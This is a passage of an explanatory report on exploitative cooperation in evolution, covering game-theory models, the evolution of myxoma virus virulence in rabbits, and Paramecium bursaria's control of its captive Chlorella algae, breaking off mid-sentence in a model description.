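# Cooperation and Exploitation in Evolution: Why Unequal Partnerships Can Last

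## What exploitation and evolutionary stability mean

Exploitative cooperation is a partnership in which each side does at least as well as it would under its available alternatives, but one side takes most of the gain. Biologists find such partnerships between hosts and the microbes inside them, and economists find them in labour markets. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, can construct examples using only a few numbers. Explaining why these partnerships last requires separate explanations of why the weaker party does not leave and why the stronger party does not seize everything at once and destroy the weaker one.

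A badly paid job is an everyday example. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), a worker's labour is worth $10 an hour to an employer. The worker needs $2 an hour to subsist and earns $3. The job creates a surplus of $8 an hour, of which the employer gets $7 and the worker gets $1. The arrangement continues because the worker has no other job to go to and the employer would lose $7 an hour without a worker.

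### Who gains and who loses

Biologists classify social behaviour by its effects on the individual who acts and on the recipient. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) sets out a scheme, going back to the biologist W. D. Hamilton, in which these effects are measured as offspring gained or lost over a lifetime.

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
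| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

West and colleagues define cooperation as behaviour that benefits the recipient and that natural selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. Elephant dung feeds dung beetles, but producing it is not cooperation, because elephants would do so even if there were no beetles. Mutualism is cooperation between species. In *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*, Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues (2019) use the same plus and minus signs for lasting associations between species. Both partners gain in a mutualism, while in parasitism one gains and the other loses. They also describe host exploitation, a special case of parasitism in which the larger partner captures a smaller one that would grow faster outside.

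There is much less agreement about exploitation. Barker and Bronstein (2016), in *Temporal Structure in Cooperative Interactions*, reserve the word "exploiter" for an individual that takes a benefit and provides none, such as an insect that chews through the side of a flower and drinks the nectar without touching the pollen. The employer above would not qualify, since the employer pays a wage. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treat exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and they allow that the victim may come out ahead. Meskó (2026), in *General Exploitation Theory*, drops fairness and proposes a counterfactual test based on the feature of the worker's position that the employer uses, here the lack of other jobs. If the employer would have to offer better terms for the same contribution without that feature, the difference is an advantage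 gained by exploitation. The test does not require a net loss to the worker, a lack of consent or prior inequality. Even within the study of mutualism, the word covers various behaviours, and *The exploitation of mutualisms* notes that some of them do no significant harm.

In this report, exploitation means using a stronger position to gain from another party while leaving it worse off, or to take most of a jointly produced gain. The definition does not rely on a notion of fairness because it has to cover viruses and algae, which have none, as well as employers. It requires a stronger position because shares alone can misidentify the exploiter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hiker, lost in a desert, who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If the hiker values survival at $1 million, 99.9% of the surplus goes to the hiker. Judged on shares alone, the hiker would be exploiting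 the seller, despite plainly not holding the stronger position. Whether the seller exploits the hiker is harder to settle, because the hiker is worse off than at a fair price but far better off than with no sale.

### Better off than what?

The same difficulty affects every claim that a partnership benefits both sides, because a benefit has to be measured against a baseline. At least three baselines are in use: an equal split of the surplus, the best alternative actually available, and a world without the exploiter. To see how much they can differ, suppose that in the wage example, before hiring anyone, the employer fenced off common land where the worker could have earned $5 an hour.

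| Baseline | Worker's hourly income under it | Actual wage of $3, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the $8 surplus | $6 | $3 worse |
| Best available alternative | $2 | $1 better |
| World without the employer | $5 | $2 worse |

The worker is better off with the job than with the available alternatives, so we can expect the worker to stay. But the worker would be better off still in a world without the employer, and that difference measures how much the employer's presence has harmed the worker.

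Economists and biologists have each based theories on this gap. The economist John Roemer, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, tests for exploitation by imagining that a group withdraws from society with a specified set of assets. The rest of society exploits the group if the group would gain by leaving, the rest would lose, and the rest dominates the group. By this test, medieval serfs were exploited, assuming their lords' "protection" was worth little, because they would have been better off with their own land and labour and no lord to pay.

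Sørensen and colleagues review a model by Law and Dieckmann in which a host captures members of a free-living species, and free-living individuals reproduce more slowly because they defend themselves. If defence slows reproduction enough, captives reproduce faster than free individuals that live alongside the host. They would do even better if there were no host. The difference between these two comparisons matters for algae held inside single-celled hosts. Sørensen and colleagues call the end state of the model a mutualism, which is correct if captives are compared with free individuals living beside the host.

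Once a partner can no longer live alone, comparing the partnership with the available alternative is a very weak test of benefit, because any partnership counts as beneficial when the alternative is death. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026) point out in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* that two species can come to depend on each other completely while one or both do no better, or even worse, than before the association began. Benefit is also measured unevenly. Biologists routinely compare hosts with and without their microbes, but according to *The symbiont side of symbiosis* they rarely run the matching experiment on the microbes, so many claims of mutual benefit rest on data from one partner.

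### The donation game

Game theory reduces the problem to costs and benefits. In the donation game, a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A cooperator incurs a cost *c* to give the other player a larger benefit *b*, while a defector does neither. The table follows the layout in *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026), with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1; the row player's payoff comes first.

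| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | *b* − *c*, *b* − *c* = 2, 2 | −*c*, *b* = −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | *b*, −*c* = 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Against a cooperator, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, defecting earns 0 and cooperating earns −1. Defecting earns 1 more in both cases, so two players who each follow their own interest will both defect and earn 0, although they would have earned 2 each if both had cooperated.

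Replicator dynamics carries this logic over to populations. It is a rule by which strategies that earn more than their population's average become more common. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), each individual has a base fitness, meaning its reproductive success before any games, and payoffs add to it or subtract from it. Then:

new share of a strategy = old share × (fitness of the strategy ÷ average fitness)

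Suppose a population has a base fitness of 2 and is half cooperators and half defectors. Cooperators meet each type half the time, so their fitness is 2 + ½(2) + ½(−1) = 2.5. Defectors have a fitness of 2 + ½(3) + ½(0) = 3.5, and the average is 3. The cooperators' share in the next generation is 0.5 × 2.5 ÷ 3, or about 42%. It falls to 33% and then 25% in the following two generations. As *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) shows, the fitness gap between the two strategies is always *c*, however many cooperators remain, so the decline ends only when there are none. Selection thus lowers the population's average fitness from 3 to 2.

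This process involves no planning. According to *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory*, from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, the players need not be rational; they only need to carry strategies that pass to their offspring. A virus can therefore have a strategy in the same sense as a person. Inheritance need not be genetic, since the same equations can describe habits and norms that people copy from one another.

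The other central concept is the evolutionarily stable strategy, which John Maynard Smith introduced in 1972: a strategy that, once common, no rare alternative can displace by natural selection. Call the common strategy S and the rare one M. S is stable if, for every possible M, one of two things holds:

- S earns more against S than M does.
- S and M earn the same against S, but S earns more against M than M earns against itself.

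Defection in the donation game meets the first condition because a defector earns 0 among defectors, while a cooperator earns −1. Cooperation meets neither condition because a defector earns 3 among cooperators, while a cooperator earns 2.

The second condition deals with ties. Suppose two players who both choose A earn 2 each, while every other pairing pays 1 each. In a population of B-players, a single A-player earns 1, like everybody else, so selection does not act against it. Once a few A-players exist and meet one another, they earn 2 and spread. B is therefore an equilibrium, because no individual can gain by switching, but it is not evolutionarily stable.

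A stable strategy can also mix behaviors and be wasteful. In the Hawk-Dove game of Maynard Smith and George Price, two animals contest a resource. Suppose the resource is worth 4 and an injury subtracts 8. Two Hawks fight and average −2 each, a Hawk takes all 4 from a Dove, and two Doves share the resource for 2 each. The stable strategy is to play Hawk half the time, which earns an average of 1. Each animal would earn 2 if all of them always played Dove, but that isn't stable because a single Hawk among them would earn 4.

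### Why the weaker side stays

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before, so defecting today may bring defection tomorrow. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, restates a classic result known as the folk theorem: if the game goes on long enough, any feasible pair of payoffs can be an equilibrium, provided both players get more than they would from mutual defection. The payoffs need not be equal. Suppose one player in the donation game always cooperates and the other cooperates every second round. The first averages −1 + ½(3) = 0.5 per round and the second averages 3 − ½(1) = 2.5. The second player gets five-sixths of the joint gain, but the first still does better than the zero that mutual defection would give. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's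 Dilemma* (2019) describes a stable relationship of this general type. Extortion strategies, which hold one player's surplus at a fixed multiple of the other's, are designed to produce such inequality.

A lopsided outcome can be an equilibrium without being likely. In Nowak's simulations of the donation game, populations of 1,000 under strong selection cooperated nearly all the time when between 0.5% and 5% of individuals switched to a random strategy each generation, even where the cost of cooperating was close to the benefit. But any individual in these simulations could copy any other, and none held a permanently stronger position. In unequal partnerships, such as those between a worker and an employer or an alga and its host, one partner cannot take the other's position by copying its strategy.

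All lasting voluntary partnerships meet the participation condition, which is that each party must get at least as much by staying as from its outside option, meaning what it would get by leaving, given the world as it is. The worker's $3 wage is more than the $2 outside option, so the condition holds. It would hold for the worker at any wage from $2 upwards, and the employer gains at any wage below $10, so the terms within that $8 range depend on power. The cost of leaving reduces the outside option. If another town offers $3.50 but moving there costs the equivalent of $1 an hour, the outside option is $2.50 and the worker stays. Barker and Bronstein apply similar reasoning to resistance in nature, where they expect no response to an exploiter if responding would lose more than it saved.

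The condition also gives the stronger side a reason to make leaving worse. If the worker's outside option falls from $2 to $1, a wage of $1.50 is enough to keep the worker. Even under a bargaining rule that treats both sides alike, the worker's pay falls when the outside option gets worse. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. If each dollar matters equally to both, the worker gets $6 when the outside option is $2, and $5 when it is zero. Critics object that the rule takes the outside options as given, however they came about.

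### Why the stronger side does not kill

The participation condition concerns the weaker party's choice, but the stronger party can often choose between living off its partner and consuming it. The keep-or-kill comparison is between the future yield of a living partner and what the exploiter gains by destroying or replacing it.

Suppose an exploiter can either kill its partner and gain 20 units at once, or spare it and collect 3 units per period, starting now. If the arrangement has a 0.9 chance of continuing after each period, sparing the partner yields an expected total of 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.9² × 3 + … = 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30 units, so the exploiter does better to spare it. If the chance is 0.8, the expected total is only 15, and the exploiter does better to kill it. The two options are equal at a chance of 0.85. A modest change in how long the relationship is likely to last can therefore decide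 whether the exploiter spares its partner, even if the partner produces the same amount each period.

Controlling a partner usually takes resources. If guarding it uses 1 unit per period, the net yield drops to 2 and the partner with the 0.9 chance is worth exactly 20, the same as its value dead. Guarding can also benefit the partner. If the chance of continuing is 0.8, guarding that uses 0.5 units per period and raises the chance to 0.9 increases the partner's value from 15 to 25, which makes sparing it worthwhile.

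Replacement enters on the other side of the comparison. Say a new partner would also be worth 30 but costs 25 to find and subdue. Killing the old one then brings 20 plus a net 5, which is still less than 30. If the cost of finding and subduing falls to 15, killing brings 35 and the old partner is no longer safe. In general, sparing pays when

(yield − cost of control) ÷ (1 − chance of continuing) > gain from killing + net value of a replacement

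An exploiter does not need to be able to do this calculation, because inherited types that leave more offspring become more common. Suppose two types start in equal numbers, one that spares its partners and leaves 30 offspring and one that kills them and leaves 20. By the replicator rule, the sparing type makes up 60% of the next generation. The calculation ignores the advantage of reproducing early in a growing population, where early offspring have time to multiply and later ones therefore count for less. It also assumes that the exploiter that spares a partner is the one that benefits later. If a rival can take the partner over, the original exploiter is less likely to get another period with it, and selection starts to favour killing.

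## How deadly the myxoma virus became in rabbits

The myxoma virus is the textbook case of a parasite that evolved to kill its host more slowly. Australian researchers released it in 1950 to control wild rabbits. In its natural host, a South American forest rabbit called the tapeti, the virus causes a skin tumour that does little harm and lasts several weeks. In the European rabbit, which settlers had brought to Australia, it causes myxomatosis, a disease that suppresses the immune system and at first killed nearly every animal that caught it. Mosquitoes and fleas carry the virus between rabbits on their mouthparts. It does not multiply inside the insects, so its spread depends largely on how long an infected rabbit survives with plenty of virus in its skin.

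### Which strains took over

Researchers inoculated rabbits with myxoma virus at five sites in the Murray Valley of south-eastern Australia between March and November 1950 (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015, *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*). The virus spread poorly and seemed to die out, but it reappeared in December, helped by floods that let mosquitoes breed in normally dry country. Within three months, observers had recognised cases across more than 600,000 square miles (Marshall, Dyce and colleagues, 1955, *Studies in the epidemiology of infectious myxomatosis of rabbits*). Some districts lost 99% or more of their rabbits.

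The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues tracked how the virus changed. They still had the original strain, and they had laboratory rabbits, which belong to the same species as wild rabbits but whose ancestors had never been exposed to the disease. They gave a small dose of each field strain to five or six of these rabbits, recorded how many died and how soon, and sorted the strains into five grades. They relied largely on survival time because six rabbits are too few to distinguish a strain that kills 99.5% from one that kills 95%.

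| Grade | Share of laboratory rabbits killed | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 13 days or less |
| 2 | 95–99% | 14–16 days |
| 3 | 70–95% | 17–29 days |
| 4 | 50–70% | 29–50 days |
| 5 | under 50% | not determined |

The released strain killed an estimated 99.8% of rabbits, usually in 10 to 12 days. Within two years, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, strains that killed 90–99% dominated, even though virulent virus was still being released. In later samples, up to 1981, grade 3 strains were the most common, grade 4 strains were a minority, and grade 1 strains were rare.

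In November 1954, researchers carried out a large release of a highly virulent European strain at Lake Urana in New South Wales to test whether a deadlier strain could become dominant again. It infected an estimated 70% of the area's rabbits that summer, but most of the strains collected there the following summer were of low virulence (Marshall and Fenner, 1958).

Much the same happened in Europe. In June 1952 the owner of a French estate inoculated two rabbits with the virus, which then spread across western Europe. It reached Britain in 1953 and killed about 99% of the wild rabbits there. By 1962, 64% of 222 British samples were grade 3.

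Experiments with mosquitoes explain why milder strains replaced the original one. A mosquito picks up enough virus only when the concentration in the rabbit's skin is above a threshold. Grade 1 strains reached it quickly but soon killed the rabbit, while grade 4 strains stayed above it for a long time. The grade 5 strain in the experiment spread poorly, probably because the rabbit's immune system soon controlled it. Results with fleas were similar. The rabbits that infected the most fleas were those that stayed ill for several weeks and then died. Rabbits that recovered were poor sources of virus, whichever strain they had.

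### How the rabbits changed

The rabbits were evolving too. Marshall and Fenner caught young wild rabbits at Lake Urana after successive epidemics, raised them to four months old and infected them with a grade 3 strain called KM13. They stored the strain at −70 °C so that every group received the same virus, and checked that the rabbits had no immunity from earlier infection. Marshall and Douglas (1961) later added a fifth group.

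| Year of capture | Rabbits tested | Killed by KM13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 41 | 88% |
| 1954 | 116 | 80% |
| 1955 | 31 | 45% |
| 1956 | 35 | 54% |
| 1958 | 142 | 26% |

KM13 killed about 88% of laboratory rabbits throughout, so the change was in the wild rabbits. The 1955 and 1956 groups were small, and the difference between them may be due to chance. Marshall and Fenner also suggested that the parents that survived the virulent strain of 1954–55 were unusually resistant. Wild rabbits were resistant to the original strain too. At Ouyen in Victoria, it killed 37 of 43 wild rabbits (86%), compared with the usual 99.8%.

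Milder strains probably sped up the evolution of resistance in rabbits. Marshall and Fenner pointed out that the original strain left few survivors, and that many of the surviving males were sterile. Males that had escaped infection would have fathered most of the next generation, passing on no particular resistance. When milder strains took over, more infected rabbits lived to breed.

Resistance also helps to explain why grade 3 strains dominated in the wild, even though grade 4 strains spread best from laboratory rabbits. A resistant rabbit suppresses the virus, so a grade 3 strain makes it about as ill as a milder strain would make a laboratory rabbit. Kerr and colleagues consider this the most likely explanation.

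### The trade-off theory

For much of the twentieth century, many biologists expected parasites to evolve towards harmlessness, because a parasite that kills its host loses the place where it lives. This idea became known as the law of declining virulence. The myxoma virus does little harm to the tapeti, and it seemed that the same would eventually be true for the European rabbit.

In the early 1980s Roy Anderson and Robert May, and separately Paul Ewald, challenged this view. *Virulence and Pathogen Multiplication* summarises their argument: the same processes that harm the host can also help the parasite spread, so a very mild parasite may fail because it is not contagious enough. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* traces the idea to Anderson and May's attempt to explain the myxomatosis data. The theory compares strains by their reproduction number, R0, which is how many new infections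 one infected host causes in a population where everyone is susceptible:

R0 = *b* ÷ (*m* + *a* + *g*)

Here *b* is the rate at which an infected host infects others (not the benefit in the donation game), *m* is the natural death rate, *a* is virulence, the added death rate caused by infection, and *g* is the recovery rate. An infection ends when the host dies or recovers, so its average length is 1 ÷ (*m* + *a* + *g*). R0 is *b* multiplied by that length.

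Suppose transmission rises with virulence but ever more slowly, so that *b* = *k*√*a*, where *k* is a constant. Suppose also that *m* + *g* = 0.04 per day.

| Virulence *a* | Transmission *b* | Average length of infection | Hosts killed by the infection | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1*k* | 20 days | 20% | 2.0*k* |
| 0.04 | 0.2*k* | 12.5 days | 50% | 2.5*k* |
| 0.16 | 0.4*k* | 5 days | 80% | 2.0*k* |

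Raising virulence from 0.01 to 0.04 doubles transmission and shortens the infection by less than half, so R0 rises. Raising it to 0.16 doubles transmission again but cuts the infection from 12.5 days to 5, so R0 falls back. With this curve, the best virulence always equals *m* + *g*.

The result depends on how transmission changes with virulence. If transmission rose in direct proportion to virulence, R0 would keep rising and the deadliest strain would always win. If neither transmission nor recovery depended on virulence, harming the host would only shorten the infection, and the mildest strain would win. The old law therefore describes one special case. It also fits the evidence poorly, since tuberculosis and gonorrhoea are ancient diseases and probably as harmful as they ever were. Drew, Stevens and King (2021), in *Microbial evolution and transitions along the parasite–mutualist continuum*,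 describe conditions that favour milder parasites, including a shortage of alternative hosts and a route of spread that improves when the host does well, as when parents pass the parasite to their offspring.

*Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs* notes that researchers originally described the benefit of virulence in myxoma as slower recovery, and only later presented evidence that virulence also raised the transmission rate. Slower recovery alone is enough to make an intermediate level of virulence optimal for the virus. With no natural deaths, *b* fixed, and *g* = 0.0004 ÷ *a*, the infection lasts 20 days on average at *a* = 0.01, because most rabbits recover, and also at *a* = 0.04, because most die. At *a* = 0.02 it lasts 25 days, so that strain infects the most new hosts.

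### Restraint without benefit to the host

The formula counts what happens to a host only insofar as it affects the spread of the virus. A recovered, immune rabbit and a dead one count the same, because neither infects other rabbits. In the keep-or-kill comparison, a rabbit has a future yield only while it remains contagious. Even the best strain in the first example kills half its hosts, and the grade 3 strains that prevailed in Australia killed 70–95% of laboratory rabbits.

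The rabbit gets nothing from the virus and cannot leave. It would do better uninfected, so the relationship fails the participation condition and is exploitation without cooperation. The virus also harms whole populations. Each year from 1978 to 1980, Parer, Conolly and Sobey (*Myxomatosis*, 1985) introduced a very mild strain into two rabbit populations at Urana to immunise them against the field strains. Within two years, one population had grown eightfold and the other twelvefold. After nearly three decades of evolution on both sides, the virus was still holding rabbit numbers far below what they would have been without it.

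### Competition inside one host

R0 is calculated as if each strain had a host to itself. When two strains share a host, a strain that harms the host less also keeps it alive for the other strain.

This example uses a mild strain with *a* = 0.04 and a harsh one with *a* = 0.16, again with *m* + *g* = 0.04. It assumes that when two strains divide a host equally, each transmits at half its usual rate, and the host's added death rate is the average of the rates the two strains would cause alone. The table gives the number of new infections that the strain in each row causes.

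| | Other strain mild | Other strain harsh |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild** | 1.25*k* | 0.71*k* |
| **Harsh** | 1.43*k* | 1.00*k* |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with higher virulence as defection, so selection within shared hosts raises virulence above the level that maximises R0.

It is uncertain how much this affected myxoma. Kerr and colleagues reason that a milder mutant must have been at a slight disadvantage in the rabbit where it first arose, which makes its initial success harder to explain. But a mosquito delivers only a few virus particles, so most rare variants are lost by chance. That should also limit the variety of strains competing in the next rabbit.

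Strains can also compete for uninfected rabbits. A very lethal strain that arrives first may kill the susceptible rabbits in an area before a milder one gets there. R0 does not account for this advantage. Kerr and colleagues give early arrival as one way deadly strains could prevail locally, even though field strains outcompeted the virulent virus in experimental releases.

### Deadlier strains return

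In 1958 Marshall and Fenner had already raised the possibility that resistant rabbits would select for a deadlier virus. The trade-off formula predicts this too. If the rabbits recover faster, so that *m* + *g* rises from 0.04 to 0.09, the best virulence in the first example also rises from 0.04 to 0.09. This is because the virus loses less time to spread by killing a rabbit that would soon have cleared the infection anyway.

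Field strains began to change in that direction. Edmonds, Nolan and colleagues (1975), in *Myxomatosis*, found that virulence was increasing in the Mallee region of Victoria, where rabbits were highly resistant. In Britain, nearly 36% of the strains tested in 1981 were grade 2 and fewer than 2% were grade 4.

*Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022) summarises the group's 2017 findings on Australian viruses from the 1990s. In laboratory rabbits, these strains caused few of the usual skin lumps but often a collapse of the immune system, with bacteria spreading through the organs. Some killed faster than the 1950 strain. The group interpreted this as an adaptation to resistance in wild rabbits. British viruses caused a similar disease although they shared almost no mutations with the Australian ones, so the two virus populations had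 evolved this effect independently.

The 2022 study tested newer strains. Three of the five collected in 2012 were grade 1, and every laboratory rabbit given them died, or became so ill that the researchers killed it, within 9 to 13 days. A fourth was grade 2. The fifth was much milder, and five of the six rabbits given it were still eating and drinking when the researchers ended the trial on day 19. The virus had not converged on a single level of harm.

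The researchers' next rabbits came from a new supplier and turned out to be partly resistant. A 1993 virus that had killed earlier laboratory rabbits in 11 to 13 days took an average of 16.5 days to kill these, which moved it from grade 1 to the border between grades 2 and 3. A strain that seems extremely virulent in laboratory rabbits may therefore be only moderately virulent in the wild rabbits it evolved with. Kerr and colleagues propose that selection favoured viruses that provoke less inflammation in the skin, because they can multiply there for longer. If so, the sudden deaths are partly a side effect of the virus suppressing the immune response. The researchers also warn that the modern grades are not directly comparable with Fenner's, because the disease has changed.

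Fenner's grades, which are based on survival time, may have made field strains look milder than they were. Parer, Sobey and colleagues (1994) infected 1,392 offspring of wild rabbits with seven strains and found that average survival time did not track the share of rabbits killed. Cooke (2024), in *Problems with Fenner and Marshall's method of estimating myxoma virus virulence*, argues that the method delayed recognition that the virus had kept pace with the rabbits. The early fall in lethality from 99.8% is not in doubt, but the long plateau at grade 3 may partly reflect how researchers assigned the grades.

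Rabbits' resistance to the virus also rose unevenly. In *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, Cooke, Taggart and Patel (2023) combined 37 Australian trials and found that resistance rose quickly for 10 years, levelled off for another 10 to 15, and rose sharply again after European rabbit fleas became established as a second carrier. The trials stopped in 1995, and nobody had measured resistance in the almost 30 years since. Current accounts of the arms race therefore rest on much better evidence about the virus than about wild rabbits.

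### The trade-off in other diseases

Researchers have found the first half of the trade-off, a link between virulence and transmission, in several other diseases. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* lists malaria in mice and humans, HIV, a bacterium that infects water fleas and a parasite of monarch butterflies. The second half, that transmission levels off as virulence rises, is harder to establish. An intermediate level of virulence is optimal only if this happens, and *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* notes that most models assume it but few studies have tested it.

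One of the more direct tests used *Mycoplasma gallisepticum*, a bacterium that had recently jumped to a new host species and makes the tissue around the eyes swell. The researchers infected animals with many strains and measured how fast each spread to uninfected companions. According to *Experimental evidence for stabilizing selection on virulence in a bacterial pathogen*, strains that caused more swelling spread faster, but strains that caused intermediate swelling had the highest estimated fitness. The number of bacteria in a host had little or no direct effect on transmission, which fits poorly with the usual explanation that faster multiplication causes both the harm and the spread.

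The pattern does not hold for parasites that reach new hosts through the environment, such as from soil or water. *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* compiled 22 studies of such parasites and found no common relationship between virulence and transmission. Some of these parasites spread only by killing the host, and others can survive outside it for long periods. The host's death therefore does not always end transmission, whereas it does for a virus that depends on a mosquito biting a living rabbit.

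## Algae kept inside a single-celled host

The myxoma virus exploits a host much larger than itself, but in *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled microbe common in ponds, the host is the exploiter. It keeps hundreds of green algae of the genus *Chlorella* inside its cell and lives partly on the sugar they make. Biologists long described this relationship as a mutualism. Because both partners can also live apart, researchers can grow each alone and measure which of them gains from living together.

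### How the host captures algae

Asari and Kodama (2026), in *Mitochondrial density and cell area changes in the ciliate Paramecium bursaria*, put the host's length at 100–150 micrometres and the number of algae inside it at about 700. Jenkins (2024), in *Mutualism on the edge*, describes how the algae get there. The host feeds by engulfing other microbes, and it initially treats algae like any other food, closing a membrane around them and adding digestive enzymes. Most of the algae die. A piece of the membrane buds off around each survivor, forming a separate compartment that shields the alga from the enzymes. These compartments settle just beneath the host's surface, where the algae divide. When the host divides, its daughter cells inherit algae.

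A compartment can also come loose from the surface and fuse with vesicles full of enzymes, which kill the alga inside.

Sørensen and colleagues cite an estimate that the algae release 57% of the carbon they fix by photosynthesis to the host, mostly as the sugar maltose. The algae also give off oxygen, and the host supplies carbon dioxide and nitrogen, although biologists have not settled which nitrogen compound it provides. An alga in bright light may have more sugar than it can use and too little nitrogen to grow, in which case losing sugar does it little harm. Comparing how fast algae multiply inside and outside the host is therefore a better test of whether they lose from the exchange than measuring how much carbon they release.

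### Growth inside and outside the host

Lowe, Minter and colleagues (2016) ran this test in *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*. They grew hosts with and without algae in darkness and at three light levels, and gave them either plentiful bacteria to eat or about one-sixteenth as many. They also extracted algae from hosts and grew them alone under the same light. Each combination had three replicate cultures.

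Whether the hosts benefited from the algae depended on light. In darkness, hosts with algae declined in number. In low light, they did no better than hosts without algae. In the brightest light, they grew 2.1 times as fast as hosts without algae when food was plentiful and 5.0 times as fast when it was scarce.

Hosts contained the most algae in low light, fewer in darkness and the fewest in the brightest light. Algae cultured without a host grew denser with each increase in light, so bright light was not harming them. Lowe and colleagues conclude that the host was limiting the number of algae inside it. Each alga makes more sugar in bright light, so the host can get what it needs from fewer algae and give them less nitrogen. Dean, Minter and Sørensen had earlier derived this pattern from a mathematical model of the nutrient exchange in *Host control and nutrient trading in a photosynthetic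 symbiosis* (2016).

The host may control its algae partly through nitrogen. Captive algae used light less efficiently than free algae at every light level, which is a typical sign of nutrient shortage. In *Genetic basis for the establishment of endosymbiosis in Paramecium*, researchers silenced 32 host genes. Silencing one of them, *glnA*, which codes for an enzyme that builds nitrogen into an amino acid, sharply reduced the number of algae.

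Lowe and colleagues measured density, comparing the number of algae in a free culture with the number of captive algae in a culture of hosts. They started the free cultures at the density that captive algae had in darkness. Free algae then became more numerous as the light increased, while the total number of captive algae fell in the brightest light. Sørensen and colleagues summarise this result as faster growth outside the host at every light level. However, the density evidence that captivity harms the algae is strongest in bright light, which is also where hosts gain most from having algae.

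Some algae escaped and lived in the water around their hosts, but only in small numbers. Lowe and colleagues found the most escaped algae in low light and none in bright light, where algae had the most to gain from leaving. The participation condition has little to do with why these algae stay, because the host keeps them behind a membrane that it controls.

A steady number of algae does not by itself show that the host controls them. In a model of *P. bursaria* from *Modeling endosymbioses* (Souza, Solowiej-Wedderburn and colleagues, 2024), the number stays stable simply because host and algae need different nutrients to grow. Better evidence of control is that algae inside the host decline in the same light that makes free-living algae flourish. In *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis*, Minter, Lowe and colleagues (2018) tested five pairings of host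 and alga, one from Britain and four from Japan. In all five, algal numbers peaked in low light and fell in brighter light.

A captive alga can make far more sugar than a free one and still leave fewer descendants, because most of the carbon it fixes may go to the host. Jenkins cites work in which the chloroplast, the part of the cell that carries out photosynthesis, became up to six times larger inside the host, and carbon fixation rose up to sixteenfold.

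### Viruses, predators and poor water

Free algae in a pond face enemies that are absent from a flask. According to *Intracellular symbiosis of algae with possible involvement of mitochondrial dynamics*, living inside *Paramecium* protects algae from the viruses that infect *Chlorella*. Jenkins adds that it protects them from predators, and calls the partnership generally beneficial to both sides. Lowe and colleagues left such threats out of their experiment, but accept that they could make captivity more beneficial to the algae. The Microbiology Society's *Friends with benefits, or exploitation?* reports that they plan to repeat the work with predators present, though in the same article Lowe still calls the relationship "almost certainly an exploitation".

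The host's protection against chloroviruses has limits. In *Catalysis of Chlorovirus Production by the Foraging of Bursaria truncatella*, Al-Ameeli, Al-Sammak and colleagues (2021) found that production of these viruses increased when *B. truncatella*, a larger microbe, fed on *P. bursaria*. The protection presumably fails when something breaks the host open. *P. bursaria* itself eats algae, so part of the benefit of living inside a host is safety from being eaten by hosts. Algae do better inside than outside when predators such as the hosts themselves are present, though this advantage shrinks as hosts become more numerous.

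The case that captivity benefits the algae is stronger when nutrients are scarce. In *The closed nutrient recycling system in the Paramecium-Chlorella photosymbiosis contributes to survival*, Okada, Fujiwara and colleagues (2025) grew *Chlorella* outside its host, in the light, in water without nitrogen. The algae roughly doubled in number in a week and then almost stopped dividing. By day 14 many were nearly colourless and some had broken apart. Algae inside hosts in the same water stayed green, and their number per host held steady for at least three weeks, even though the hosts had no other food.

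Whether the algae gain therefore depends on conditions outside the host. They would do better outside in bright, safe water with plenty of nutrients, and there the relationship is exploitation without cooperation. Captivity may be better for them when the water is poor in nitrogen or full of viruses. The host still controls how many algae it keeps and takes most of their sugar, so the term "exploitative cooperation" fits in that case.

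### How a victim can become trapped

Daughter cells of *P. bursaria* inherit their algae, which ties the success of the algae to that of the host. It is easy to see why a host would gain from passing on its algae, but less obvious why selection on the algae would favour this too. *Symbiosis through exploitation and the merger of lineages in evolution* (Law and Dieckmann, 1998) presents a model in which selection on the exploited partner does favour it, even though the exploiter gives nothing in return.

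The model has two species, an exploiter and a victim. Members of each can live free or joined to a member of the other. Two traits evolve in each species, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Leakage:** how readily an individual loses resources to its partner while joined.
- **Joint reproduction:** how far a joined individual's offspring are born already joined to offspring of the partner.

The rate of joint births depends on the product of the two species' values for the second trait, so either species can prevent joint births by keeping its value at zero. At the start, the exploiter leaks nothing, the victim leaks, and joint births are very rare.

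Suppose first that defence has no drawbacks for the victim. A victim that leaks less has more offspring while joined, so selection reduces leakage. Joint births do not rise sharply, because selection favours joined offspring in the exploiter and free offspring in the victim. When populations are steady, a species with more births than deaths in one state must have more deaths than births in the other. The exploiter feeds on its partner, so it gains numbers while joined and loses them while free, and the reverse is true of the victim. Selection favours offspring born into the state in which their species gains numbers. Eventually leakage reaches zero, and being joined makes no difference to either species.

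Now suppose that defence has a cost, which the victim pays as a higher death rate when it lives free. In Law and Dieckmann's main simulation,

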